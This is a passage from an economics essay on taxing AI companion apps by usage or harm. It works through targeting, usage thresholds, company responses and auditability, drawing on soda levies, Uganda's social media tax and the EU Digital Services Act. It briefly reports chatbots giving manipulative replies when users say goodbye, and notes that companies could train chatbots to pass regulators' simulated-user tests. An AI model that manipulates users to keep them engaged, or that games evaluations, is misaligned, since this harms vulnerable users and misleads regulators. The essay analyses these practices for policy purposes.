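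Even so, that tax removed only about 30% of the loss from the pollution. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), also puts the figure at less than a third. Fullerton and West had earlier estimated 62% in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (2010). The lower figure is probably more reliable, because Knittel and Sandler had test results for the cars themselves, whereas Fullerton and West matched 1,261 cars in a spending survey to similar cars in an emissions database.

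The heaviest drinkers seem to respond least to alcohol prices in percentage terms. The British Academy's *Designing alcohol taxes* (2017) reports that when all alcohol prices rise by 1%, British households that buy more than 35 portions per adult a week cut their alcohol by 0.7%, while those that buy fewer than seven cut it by over 2%. But Diamond's weights are amounts, not percentages. A household that buys 36 portions and cuts 0.7% gives up about a quarter of a portion per adult, while one that buys six and cuts 2% gives up about an eighth, so the heavy drinkers would get about twice the weight. Someone who spends three hours a day with a companion could likewise get more weight than a light user, even with a smaller percentage response.

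Two groups that a government wants to protect can respond differently to the same tax. In *How Well Targeted Are Soda Taxes?* (2020), Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell modelled the drinks that British people buy on the go. They predict that a typical soda tax would reduce the sugar people get from these drinks, and that the reduction would be over 40% larger for people aged 13 to 21 than for people over 40. But people whose overall diet is high in sugar would respond less than those who eat a moderate amount. A levy on AI companions might likewise work well for teenagers and badly for the most dependent adults, or the reverse.

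Diamond's simple average also assumes that each person's use depends only on the price they face. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes, gives an example with two drivers who slow each other down. A toll keeps the price-sensitive driver off the road, but the emptier road attracts the other one, and the best toll is zero. By contrast, if a levy on companions led some people to spend more evenings with friends, those friends might use companions less too, and the simple average would understate the best rate.

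### How well the taxed quantity predicts harm

A government can do better than one flat rate if it can observe something that predicts harm. For example, it might set each companion app's hourly rate according to how often the app responds manipulatively when users say goodbye. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows how to estimate what such a proxy is worth.

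Each app can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its manipulation score on one axis and the harm from an hour of use on the other. A regression draws the straight line that best fits the points, and the best tax based on the score charges each app, per hour of use, the harm the line predicts. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in harm that the score accounts for. Under certain conditions, the tax achieves that same share of the additional gain from perfect targeting.

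Jacobsen and colleagues measure this share of the gain relative to a uniform tax equal to average harm, not relative to no tax. Varying the rate by a score with an R² of zero is therefore no better than charging a flat rate, though a flat rate may still be worth having. In the five-user example, the flat rate recovers 20% of the total gain, and R² applies to the other 80%. Varying the rate between users with an R² of 0.25 would therefore recover 20% + (0.25 × 80%) = 40% of the total gain.

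The result depends on three conditions. The harm from an hour on each app must not change with the tax. Use must fall in a straight line as the price rises. The gap between each app's tax rate and its true harm must be unrelated to how strongly its users respond to the tax or which other apps they would switch to. The first condition would fail if later hours did more harm than earlier ones, and the third would fail if the score missed the most harm on the apps whose users respond least to the tax.

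Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, which in effect tax cars on the fuel they burn per mile. A car's total emissions also depend on how far people drive it before scrapping it, so two models with the same rating can do very different amounts of damage. Using odometer readings from California, they found an R² of 0.29 across all vehicles, 0.18 among cars and 0.12 among trucks. For vehicles from the 1990 model year, they estimated that taxing each model on its lifetime emissions would gain $3.5 billion more than a uniform tax. A tax based on fuel economy would capture only $0.8 billion of that. Setting separate rules for cars and trucks hardly helped, because knowing whether a vehicle was a car or a truck did little to predict how long it would last.

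A proxy can also work if its errors are consistent. The laboratory ratings that American regulators use overstate how far cars travel on a gallon, but they predict newer, more realistic ratings with an R² above 0.97. A regulator who adjusted for the overstatement would lose almost nothing by using them. Similarly, a manipulation score that was double the correct value for every app would do little damage, because the regulator could halve the rate. Changing the rate would not fix a score that was too high for some apps and too low for others.

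Random errors in measuring the harm make a proxy look less predictive than it is. If half the variation in measured harm were noise, a true R² of 0.20 would appear as 0.10. This could easily happen with AI companions, since surveys of loneliness are imprecise.

### Thresholds, rising rates and age

Carnovale and Ramirez's charge above a daily threshold uses time as the predictor of harm. It works well if the people who chat longest are also harmed most by each hour. To see how close the link must be, take 100 users, 20 of whom suffer $1 of harm an hour, as before. Suppose 20 of the 100 are heavy users who chat for three hours a day, and the other 80 chat for one. A charge that starts after 90 minutes then affects only the heavy users.

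If 12 of the 20 heavy users are vulnerable, the best charge above the threshold is 60 cents an hour. It prevents $7.20 of harm a day at a cost of $3.60, for a net gain of $3.60. That is 36% of the $10 that perfect targeting would gain. The table shows how this changes with the number of heavy users who are vulnerable, and how much of the gain from perfect targeting a government could achieve by setting separate rates below and above 90 minutes.

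| Vulnerable heavy users | Flat rate | Charge only above 90 minutes | Separate rates below and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| 9 of 20 | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 0 of 20 | 20% | 0% | 25% |

In the fourth row, a fifth of heavy users and a fifth of light users are vulnerable, so heavy use is no guide to who is vulnerable. The threshold then does much worse than a flat rate, because it misses the 16 vulnerable people who chat for only an hour. It does better than a flat rate only if at least nine of the 20 heavy users are vulnerable, more than twice the four expected by chance. In the last row, where only light users are vulnerable, the best schedule charges 25 cents an hour for the first 90 minutes and nothing afterwards, the reverse of what Carnovale and Ramirez propose.

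Zhao and colleagues found that daily usage time did not predict who benefited from stopping. This gives no support to a threshold, though most of their participants used ChatGPT for work.

The case for a rate that rises with each hour is stronger if each further hour does more harm than the last. In an earlier example, each further hour did 0.25 × h dollars of harm, where h was the hours already used. Someone who stops after one hour should then face a charge of 25 cents for another, and someone who stops after three should face 75 cents. A charge that rose at the same pace would be right for both of them, and the government would need to know only their hours. But it would be too low for anyone whom short chats harmed badly, because their charge would be close to zero.

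A minimum price can act like a threshold. *Price floors and externality correction* examines the minimum price for alcohol that Scotland introduced in 2018. The policy reduced purchases most among the heaviest drinkers because they bought more of the cheapest products. A minimum price works better than a uniform alcohol tax only if an extra drink does at least moderately more harm when a heavy drinker has it than when a lighter drinker does.

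The heaviest users of a flat-rate subscription also pay the least per hour. With a minimum price of 10 cents an hour, a Character.AI subscriber paying $9.99 a month could chat for about 100 hours a month before having to pay more, but free users would have to pay from the first minute.

Age can replace hours in the same calculation. If the 20 heavy users in the table were instead the 20 youngest, a charge on them alone would do better than a flat rate only if at least nine were vulnerable. Age only has to predict the harm, not cause it. A higher rate for minors may matter less as companies bar them, so it may be more useful to know whether an hour of use does more harm to a 20-year-old than to a 50-year-old. The trials described so far don't settle this.

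Governments could also tax the products that vulnerable people prefer more heavily. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, suggest higher rates on strong spirits, which heavy drinkers buy disproportionately. If the 18% of British households that buy the most alcohol caused 95% of its external costs, varying the rates would gain about £400 million more than the best single rate. The same reasoning would support a higher rate on romantic companions only if an hour with one did more harm than an hour with a general assistant. The rate would also have to allow for users switching to another product.

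### The distribution a regulator would need

A regulator can set the best uniform rate without knowing who is vulnerable. Diamond's formula divides the harm that a small price rise prevents by the number of hours it removes. If the five users in the first example paid an extra 10 cents an hour, they would chat for half an hour less in total and avoid 10 cents of harm. Dividing 10 cents by half an hour gives the correct rate of 20 cents an hour. The trial proposed earlier, with randomly chosen hourly prices, could measure both quantities for companions once someone had put a money value on the harm.

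The regulator can't tell from that ratio how much harm the levy would leave uncorrected, or whether a threshold would do better. Every row of the threshold table has the same average harm, average hours and response to price, yet the threshold recovers from none to all of the gain, because the rows differ only in how harm and hours are related. The regulator therefore needs the joint distribution of marginal harm, the taxed quantity and responsiveness, meaning how many users have each combination of the three. Griffith and colleagues found in an earlier version of *Tax design in the alcohol market* that summary statistics can show which taxes to raise, but not the best rates when a few people cause most of the harm.

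No trial can observe this distribution person by person, because nobody can both pay the charge and not pay it in the same month. But researchers can group participants by age, usual hours and loneliness before the trial, then calculate the harm prevented per hour removed in each group. If that ratio is much higher for people who chat for over two hours a day, a threshold is worth considering. If it is about the same in every group, the regulator has found no better base than a flat hourly charge, even if a few people in each group suffer nearly all the harm.

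## How companies and users would respond

Diamond's best uniform rate depends on how many hours users give up when each hour costs more. But subscribers usually pay by the month and most other users pay nothing, so an hourly levy wouldn't make an extra hour cost either group more unless companies changed how they charge. The levy would have to work mainly by changing what companies do.

### The levy inside a monthly fee

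The user in the earlier worked example paid for each hour and valued additional time at 3 − h dollars an hour after h hours of chatting that day. On a flat subscription, additional time is free, so the same user keeps chatting until it is worth nothing to them, at 3 hours a day. If the company passes on a levy of $0.50 an hour by raising the flat monthly fee, the user still chats for 3 hours a day, because additional time is still free.

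Suppose the company also has a lighter user, who values additional time at 2 − h dollars an hour and so chats for 2 hours a day. As before, each hour costs the company $0.50 and does $0.50 of harm to other people. Both users pay the same monthly fee, which just covers the company's costs over a 30-day month. The fee is $37.50 without the levy. The levy would raise it to $75, but the companion is worth only $60 a month to the lighter user, who cancels. The company then has to charge the heavier user $90, and that user stays because 3 hours a day are worth $135 a month to them.

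| How users pay | Heavier user's day | Lighter user's day | Net gain to society per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37.50 a month, no levy | 3 hours | 2 hours | $1.50 |
| $90 a month, including the levy | 3 hours | None | $1.50 |
| $0.50 an hour, no levy | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | $2.25 |
| $1.00 an hour, including the levy | 2 hours | 1 hour | $2.50 |

A levy included in the monthly fee produces no net gain, because the heavier user chats as long as before and the lighter user's two hours were worth exactly what they cost society. Most of the gain in the last row comes simply from charging by the hour.

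However, the levy gives the company a reason to change the plan. The heavier user's third daily hour now costs the company $30 a month, including the levy, but is worth only $15 to the user. A plan limited to two hours a day could cost $60 a month instead of $90, leaving the user $15 better off. Without the levy, the third hour would cost the company $15, exactly what it is worth to the user, so nobody would gain from cutting it. A levy on a flat-fee product therefore works only if the company meters use, caps it or designs for less of it.

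### How hard to push engagement

A simple model shows what the company would weigh when it considers making its chatbot more engaging:

gain from pushing harder = (r − c − t) × extra hours + extra income from renewals

Under a flat fee, an additional hour of use brings in no direct revenue but still costs money to compute, so the company loses money on it even without a levy. Companies therefore already have a reason to discourage long use, but the prospect of renewals gives them a reason to encourage it.

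Character.AI's bankruptcy figures suggest that an hour of chat brings in about 0.35 cents of advertising and costs about 0.83 cents to compute, if all its monthly users spend two hours a day on the service. A design change that kept each user chatting for another ten minutes a day, or five hours a month, would lose about 2.4 cents per user a month. It would pay for itself if it won or kept one $9.99 subscription for every 410 users. With a levy of 1 cent an hour, it would need one for every 135 users. With the levy of 55 cents derived earlier from social media, it would need more than one for every four users, which is implausible when fewer than 5% of companion users subscribe. But even the one-cent levy is more than the company earns per hour.

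Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, give a reason to think subscription products need no such levy. In their model, a more addictive service is less attractive to join but harder to stop using. Platforms that earn money from attention accept that trade-off, while platforms that charge a price unrelated to attention choose no addictiveness. However, when they apply the model to habits, they assume that users decide whether to join before the habit forms and that they foresee it. Subscribers to a companion decide every month whether to renew, when they may already be attached. Replika sells subscriptions, yet it gave manipulative replies to 31% of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues sent it.

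*If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) models a free platform competing with one that charges a fee. A more addictive design keeps some of the free platform's users longer and drives others away. Bhargava proposes taxing the free platform's engagement and using the revenue to lower its rival's subscription price. Without that subsidy, the rival would struggle if people wanted to be on the same platform as everyone else. Companion users have less need to be on the same app as their friends, so the rival needs less help. The model also assumes that the platform charging a fee avoids addictive design, which Replika's replies suggest is not always true.

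### Adverts and in-app purchases

When adverts pay for the product, the levy reduces the profit on each hour of use. If the levy is larger than r − c, the company loses money by prolonging a conversation.

The company could recover some of the money by showing more adverts per hour. The extra interruptions would shift some of the burden to users, and might shorten conversations much as an hourly price would. The company could also close the free version. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbot platforms, shows that advertising can make it profitable to serve people who would get no useful service if subscriptions were the only source of income.

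An hourly levy could also push companies towards adverts, which Acemoglu and Johnson want to discourage with their advertising tax. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a company that can either show a free user adverts or give them an ad-free reply that may persuade them to subscribe. Under certain conditions, showing adverts becomes more attractive as subscribers become more expensive to serve. An hourly levy would add the most to the cost of serving subscribers if they chat the longest. The shift to adverts might also make the product worse, since *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds that a platform funded by subscriptions chooses higher quality than one funded by adverts.

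With in-app purchases, the levy's effect depends on what the company sells. A company that sells messages can add the levy to the price of each one, and users will probably send fewer. A company that sells gifts for the character earns as much from a $5 gift after ten minutes as after two hours, so the levy gives it a reason to shorten the conversation and ask for the gift sooner.

### A company that already charges too much

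The economist James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a company with market power may already sell less than the efficient amount, because it charges more than its costs. A tax equal to the full harm would then reduce use too much.

In the 3 − h example, a monopolist that charged by the hour would earn the most at $1.75 an hour. The user would chat for 1.25 hours a day, already below the efficient 2 hours. A levy of $0.50 an hour would lead the monopolist to raise the price to $2.00, and use would fall to 1 hour. Pass-through, the share of the levy that reaches users as a higher price, would be 50%. The value society loses from too little use would rise from $0.28 to $0.50 a day, so society would be better off without a levy than with the full $0.50.

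Even a small companion company may have market power, because a user who is attached to one character can't easily replace it. But a monopolist that charges a flat fee makes its profit from the fee and charges nothing for an extra hour of chat. It may have too few subscribers while each of them still chats for too long. Buchanan's objection is therefore strongest for companies that charge for messages and weakest for those that offer unlimited chat.

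### When companies changed the recipe

A company can also respond by making each hour of use less harmful, if the levy rewards that. Plott argues in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that a tax on a smoky factory should generally fall on the smoke, not the product. A tax on smoke gives the factory a reason to burn cleaner fuel, while a tax on its product only gives it a reason to make less.

The UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which Popa-Wyatt cites as a precedent for taxing platforms, applies this idea to sugar. When it began in April 2018, manufacturers and importers paid 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less.

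Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked the drinks on supermarket websites. Before the government announced the levy in March 2016, 51.7% of drinks eligible for the levy had more than 5 grams of sugar. By February 2019, 15.4% did, which was 33.8 percentage points below the earlier trend, compared with 7.9 points for exempt drinks such as fruit juice. More than half of the change came before the levy took effect.

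People also bought drinks with less sugar. HMRC and HM Treasury's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025) reports that the average sugar content of drinks sold fell by 46% between 2015 and 2020, from 3.8 grams to 2.1, and that no levy is due on 89% of soft drinks sold now. Some of this fall might have happened without the levy, since makers of exempt milk drinks cut their sugar by about 30% between 2017 and 2020 under a voluntary programme. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* finds that a year after the levy began, households were getting 42.6% less sugar from drinks in the top band than the earlier trend implied, though they were buying about 189 millilitres more soft drink a week in total.

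Estimates of how much of the UK soft drink levy was passed on to buyers differ widely. Scarborough and colleagues found that prices in the top band rose by 31% of the levy. In *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024) followed one supermarket until March 2020 and found that prices rose by about twice the levy. Neither team weighted prices by sales. A government that relied on users seeing a particular price could easily be disappointed, but the recipe changes didn't depend on what price buyers saw.

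The levy's thresholds also shaped those recipes. ICAEW's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), a submission from an accountants' institute, notes that a manufacturer just below a threshold has no reason to cut sugar further. HMRC and HM Treasury count 866 products containing 4 to 4.9 grams, about three-quarters of them in the upper half of that range. The UK government is lowering the threshold to 4.5 grams and has given companies until January 2028 to adjust.

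A levy on hours with a companion wouldn't encourage companies to design a better product, just as a tax on litres of soft drink doesn't encourage drinks makers to use less sugar. To encourage better design, the levy would have to vary with a measure such as the share of goodbyes that get a manipulative reply. Companies might also replace one tactic with another, such as guilt appeals with cliffhangers. Similarly, when the drinks levy began, the share of drinks containing other sweeteners rose by four percentage points, according to Luick and colleagues.

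### When users avoided the tax

From July 2018, Uganda charged users, rather than companies, 200 shillings (about 5 US cents) for each day they used any of more than 50 social media apps. The government wanted to raise revenue and reduce "gossip", so this was not a Pigouvian levy, but it is useful evidence about a flat charge for access.

Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Taxing dissent*, compared Uganda with a weighted combination of other African countries whose Twitter use had followed a similar path. The tax, a daily charge that left further use that day untaxed, reduced the number of Ugandan users by 13%. The number fell by 18% among people who tweeted less than once a day, and by 17% among those without an Apple device, who were probably poorer. Like the monthly fee in the two-user example, the tax had its largest effect on light users.

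Many people kept using the apps without paying the tax. Mwesigwa (2021) reports that the Ugandan government expected 284 billion shillings in the first year and collected 49.5 billion. The head of the tax authority blamed office Wi-Fi and VPNs, which disguise what a phone is connecting to, according to Nile Post's *URA nets only 49 bn in OTT, blames use of VPN*. Global Voices' *Uganda's social media tax is leaving people disconnected* (2019) describes people who paid for one phone and shared its connection with others. A tax on mobile money transfers, passed in the same bill, raised 157.2 billion shillings against a target of 115 billion. Ecofin Agency says the difference arose because a VPN can't hide a money transfer.

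In July 2021 Uganda replaced the daily charge with a 12% tax on internet data. Two large phone companies, Airtel and MTN, at first absorbed the tax, according to ITWeb Africa's *Uganda enforces a new 12% excise duty tax on data bundles*. Another provider, Roke Telkom, told a customer that a bundle costing 250,000 shillings would now cost 280,000, passing on the full 12%. Companies that pay the same tax can evidently pass on different shares of it to their customers.

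A government could collect the levy from AI companion companies without pursuing individual users, but VPNs would still make some users hard to count. A subscriber's bank card usually reveals their country, but a free user with a VPN can appear to live abroad. The company would owe less for that user, so it would have little reason to check where they live.

### Moving to something untaxed

Users could also move to another chatbot. Australian under-16s partly turned to AI companions after the social media ban, and a levy on companions could send people to general assistants. In simplified form, the best rate then becomes:

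levy = harm per taxed hour − share of lost hours that move × harm per untaxed hour

Suppose an hour with a companion does 50 cents of harm, and two-thirds of the hours that users give up move to a general assistant. If an hour with the assistant does the same harm, the best levy is about 17 cents an hour. If it does 20 cents of harm, the best levy is about 37 cents. If it does more than 75 cents, any levy makes things worse.

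Extending the levy to assistants would solve this problem, but it would also tax a lot of harmless work. The alternative is to define companions by what they do, as two American states already have. Rijo explains that New York's definition covers chatbots that remember users between sessions, ask them unprompted questions about their emotions, and sustain a conversation about personal matters. A company could escape a levy based on this definition by removing the unprompted questions, which would reduce harm only if the questions were causing it. California's definition excludes chatbots inside video games, so a company might put its companion in a game.

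Some companies already make their products hard to identify. Rijo reports that one AI girlfriend app uses the identifier of a QR-code scanner and another uses that of a video editor. A tax office that relied on these identifiers would miss both apps.

A company can stay under a daily threshold by splitting one product into several, but under a plain hourly levy this saves money only if small companies are exempt. The drinks levy exempts producers that make no more than a million litres a year. A similar exemption for AI companions would need to count companies under common ownership as one.

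Foreign companies with no staff or assets in the country could refuse to pay. App stores could collect the levy from them or remove their apps, as Bernstein suggests for products that break safety rules, but users could still reach them through a website. Models that run on personal devices would be even harder to tax, because no company would be counting the hours of use. GPT-J, the open model Chai started from, is small enough to run on a good home computer. Few people would set one up to save a few cents a day, but more would if the levy cost them hundreds of dollars a month, and the heaviest users would save the most.

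### Shorter sessions or better design

Suppose a user chats for two hours a day and each hour does 50 cents of harm, or $1.00 in total. The company could cut use by a fifth, reducing the harm to 80 cents. Or it could keep the two hours and redesign the chatbot so that each hour did half as much harm, reducing the total to 50 cents. Each levy in the table starts at $1.00 a day.

| Levy | Bill if use falls by a fifth | Bill if each hour does half the harm |
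|---|---|---|
| $1.00 a day per user | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 50 cents an hour | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| $2.00 an hour after the first 90 minutes | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| An hourly rate equal to the harm per hour | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| 50 cents an hour, or nothing if an hour does less than 30 cents of harm | $0.80 | $0.00 |

The redesign does more good than the shorter sessions, but neither an hourly charge nor a threshold on time rewards it. A charge per token has much the same effect as an hourly charge. A charge on revenue rewards either change only if that change also reduces the company's income. An hourly rate that varies with the harm rewards each change by the right amount.

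The last levy has a cut-off like the sugar levy's. It gives the company $1.00 for removing 50 cents of harm and nothing for any further improvement. A company that reduced its harm from 90 cents an hour to 40 would also get nothing, although it would have removed twice as much harm per hour as the company in the table. A rate that fell gradually as harm fell would avoid this, but small errors in measuring harm would then change every company's bill.

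A simple hourly charge may be enough for a harm such as lost sleep, which depends more on hours of use than on what the chatbot says. To reduce the harm, the company would still have to pass the charge on to users by the hour or find another way to end conversations earlier.

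## Which quantities a regulator could verify

An hourly rate that varied with the harm would give companies the right incentives, but a tax office would have to check both the hours and the harm. The company keeps most of the records and pays less tax when they show less use, so an auditor needs other records to compare them with. The table lists nine possible tax bases.

| Base | Who records it | How a company could lower it | Independent check | Private data exposed |
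|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active minutes | Company, phone | End a session after a shorter pause | Phone records from volunteers | When and how long someone chats |
| Messages | Company | Encourage fewer, longer messages | Test accounts | When someone writes |
| Tokens | Company, cloud provider | Divide text into fewer tokens | Computing bills, recounts of sample text | The text itself, if auditors recount it |
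| Monthly users | Company, app-tracking firms | Treat doubtful users as foreign | Outside estimates, payment records | Identity and location |
| Share of heavy users | Company | Attract more light users | Volunteers' records | Each person's total use |
| Notifications | Company, Apple and Google | Send emails instead | Test accounts | Which companion someone uses |
| Late-night use | Company, phone | Assign users to another time zone | Phone clocks | Sleeping habits |
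| Scores from simulated users | Regulator | Train the chatbot for the test | A second laboratory | None |
| Survey measures of dependence | Researchers | Steer contented users to the survey | A separate random sample | Mental health |

Messages are probably the easiest measure of use to check, because a tester can send fifty and see whether the log lists fifty. The law should require counting the user's messages rather than the chatbot's, since a company can lower the chatbot's count by merging short replies.

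The share of heavy users is a poor base for the levy. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 users chat for more than two hours a day. If the company attracts another 1,000 people who rarely visit, the share falls from 10% to 5%, though nobody chats less. Taxing the number of heavy users would avoid this, but someone who split three hours evenly between two accounts would not count as a heavy user.

Late-night use is plausibly linked to lost sleep, but a regulator couldn't tell from the log whether someone chatting at 3 a.m. is putting off going to bed or is a nurse who has just finished a shift. Apple and Google deliver most notifications that reach phones, so they could provide a second count. The law would also have to cover emails and text messages.

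Scores from simulated users, such as the goodbye tests, require no customer data, but companies can train their products to do well on them. Surveys come closest to measuring the harm but would be the hardest to base a tax on. Heavy users of Character.AI were less likely than others to answer Zhang and colleagues' second survey. Users would also have a reason to understate their dependence if they knew their answers could raise the price of their companion.

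### Three ways to spend an hour

Suppose three people each spend an hour with an AI companion. One talks to it by voice, with the phone locked in a pocket. Another sends a text every three minutes and puts the phone away in between. The third opens the app, sends nothing and leaves it on the screen while cooking.

We assume the voice call runs at 100 words a minute in turns of 25 words, and that a token is three-quarters of a word. Each text exchange takes a minute of screen time and contains 75 words, including the reply. The company logs messages less than five minutes apart as one session.

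| One hour of | Minutes on screen | Minutes in the company's log | User's messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0 | 60 | 120 | 8,000 |
| Slow texting | 20 | 57 | 20 | 2,000 |
| App left open | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50 cents an hour, the company would owe nothing for the voice call if the tax office used screen time, and 50 cents if it used the log. For the texting, it would owe 17 cents based on screen time or 48 cents based on the log. If the log ended a session after a two-minute gap instead of a five-minute one, the texting would count for almost no time.

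The voice call's token count also depends on whether the system turns speech into text first or processes the sound directly. If direct processing used ten tokens a second, an invented rate, the same call would use 36,000 tokens and the token tax would be 4.5 times as high.

Several different counts of the minutes someone spends with a companion product could all be accurate, so the law has to define a minute before anyone can audit one. The definition should depend on the harm. If the concern is lost time with other people, it is hard to decide how much time to count for a user who texts slowly over an hour, because they may have spent that hour alone or at dinner with friends.

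### Checking a company's records

AI companion companies have to store conversations, or summaries of them, for their chatbots to remember what a user said last week, so most should have some record of use. An auditor could compare that record with computing bills, subscription payments and the figures the company gives to advertisers and investors.

Average usage figures aren't enough to calculate a levy that applies only above a daily threshold. One Character.AI chief executive gave a figure of 120 minutes a day for 12 million users, and another gave 80 minutes for 20 million. If every user visited daily, the totals would be 24 million and 26.7 million hours a day, a difference of only 11%. But if the levy applied only to time beyond 60 minutes a day, and every user matched the average, the taxable hours would be 12 million a day in the first case and 6.7 million in the second.

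To calculate a threshold levy, a regulator therefore needs to know how many users spent each amount of time. The company could report these counts in five-minute bands without naming anyone. Auditors could then check a random sample of accounts on the company's own computers, without seeing the text of any conversation.

The auditor also needs to know whether the log is complete. Testers could open accounts, chat for known lengths of time and check whether every session appears. If the company leaves out sessions at random, the chance that the test misses it is:

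chance of missing it = (1 − share left out)ⁿ

If the company leaves out 5% of sessions, 100 test sessions have only a 0.6% chance of missing the omission. If it leaves out 1%, that chance is 37%, and the testers would need about 300 sessions to bring it down to 5%. The test works only if the company can't recognise the testers, so they would need ordinary phones, payment cards and habits.

Phones and app stores hold records that the company doesn't control. A phone can record how long an app is on the screen, and an app store records downloads and purchases. Neither shows how long someone used the same companion through a website on another device.

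Panels of consenting users can fill some of these gaps. Monitoring like that in Zhao and colleagues' experiment would also record use on other devices. In their follow-up, 326 of the 442 respondents shared records of how much they had used ChatGPT. The respondents had already agreed to monitoring, so other users might be less willing to share such records.

If daily use has a standard deviation of 120 minutes, a random panel of 1,000 users would estimate the average to within about 7 minutes, which is enough to tell 80 minutes from 120. But even if all of Character.AI's users were American, only about one American in 28 would be a user, so recruiters would have to contact at least 28,000 people at random to find 1,000 users. For an app with 100,000 users, they would have to contact 3.4 million. Panels are therefore practical for the largest products, but for small ones the company would have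 to supply a list of users to invite.

### A European fee based on monthly users

The European Union has already charged companies according to outside estimates of how many users they have. Its Digital Services Act, the main EU law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for their own supervision. Each company's fee must be proportionate to its average number of monthly users.

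When the European Commission set the fees for 2023, it found that companies had counted users in different ways and that some wanted to keep their figures confidential. It therefore applied one method to every company, using data from the firms Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok sued, arguing that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures.

In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted the common method and the outside data. But it annulled the decision because the Commission had put the method in an annex to the decision instead of in a delegated act, a type of EU rule to which the European Parliament and member states can object before it takes effect. The fee remained in force while the Commission corrected this. A government that taxed companions by the hour would be wise to define an hour in the law itself.

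The General Court also observed that the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. If Sensor Tower overestimated every company's users by 20%, the companies' relative sizes would stay the same. But a levy of 50 cents per user would overcharge them all by 20%, unless the regulator knew about the error and lowered the rate. A Pigouvian levy therefore needs more accurate counts than a fee that divides up a fixed cost.

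### Researchers' access under Article 40

Popa-Wyatt argues that Article 40 of the same Act is already creating much of the audit system that a harm levy would need. The article lets approved researchers request internal data from services that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers seeking data must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern a systemic risk, which can include serious harm to mental well-being. The regulator in the company's home country has 80 working days to respond, though it can take longer if it explains why. It can also require researchers to work inside a secure system that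 no data leaves, which would suit records as private as companion chats.

The Act now applies, at least in part, to one AI chatbot, ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large search engine, the first time an AI chatbot had been designated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as chat. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

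It is unclear how far those duties cover ordinary conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say there is a case that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may get data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not on how it talks to lonely users.

The published user count has the same limit. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 30 September 2026. The count excludes people who chat without searching, and the company warns readers not to use it for other purposes.

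Dedicated companions remain outside Article 40. Character.AI is too small, and Replika might not qualify at any size, because it neither searches the web nor spreads users' content to the public. In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) place such products in a regulatory grey zone.

Access has also been slow where the article does apply. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which supervises TikTok, rejected the request in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

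Even if researchers got data faster under Article 40, the process would be poorly suited to tax audits. Researchers choose their own questions and may study a company only once, while a tax office needs the same figure from every company every year. Article 40 would be more useful for testing whether a taxed quantity predicts harm.

### How the UK audits its Digital Services Tax

The UK's Digital Services Tax relies on companies to work out how much of their revenue comes from British users. The statute, under the heading *Digital services tax* (2021), counts an individual as a UK user if it is reasonable to assume they are normally in the country.

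Companies decide whether someone is a UK user from information they already hold, such as payment details, delivery addresses and IP addresses, which indicate where a device connects to the internet. HMRC's *DST33000*, a page in the tax authority's internal manual, gives the example of someone who orders wine from an IP address in Lesotho but has it billed and delivered to Runcorn. The company should count that person as a UK user. A company that holds only IP addresses can rely on them unless it has evidence to the contrary. If both British and foreign users see an advert, the company should divide the revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis, according to HMRC's *DST29000*.

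Chicago's social media tax ordinance doesn't explain how to distinguish residents from visitors, but a company has to prove that a user is from elsewhere, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Rolls Out Social Media Amusement Tax*.

HMRC checks the British returns against other data and opens enquiries where necessary. The UK government reports that it has found no avoidance or fraud, and that companies made most of their errors despite taking reasonable care. The system cost £6.3 million to set up, and the tax raised £808 million in 2024–25.

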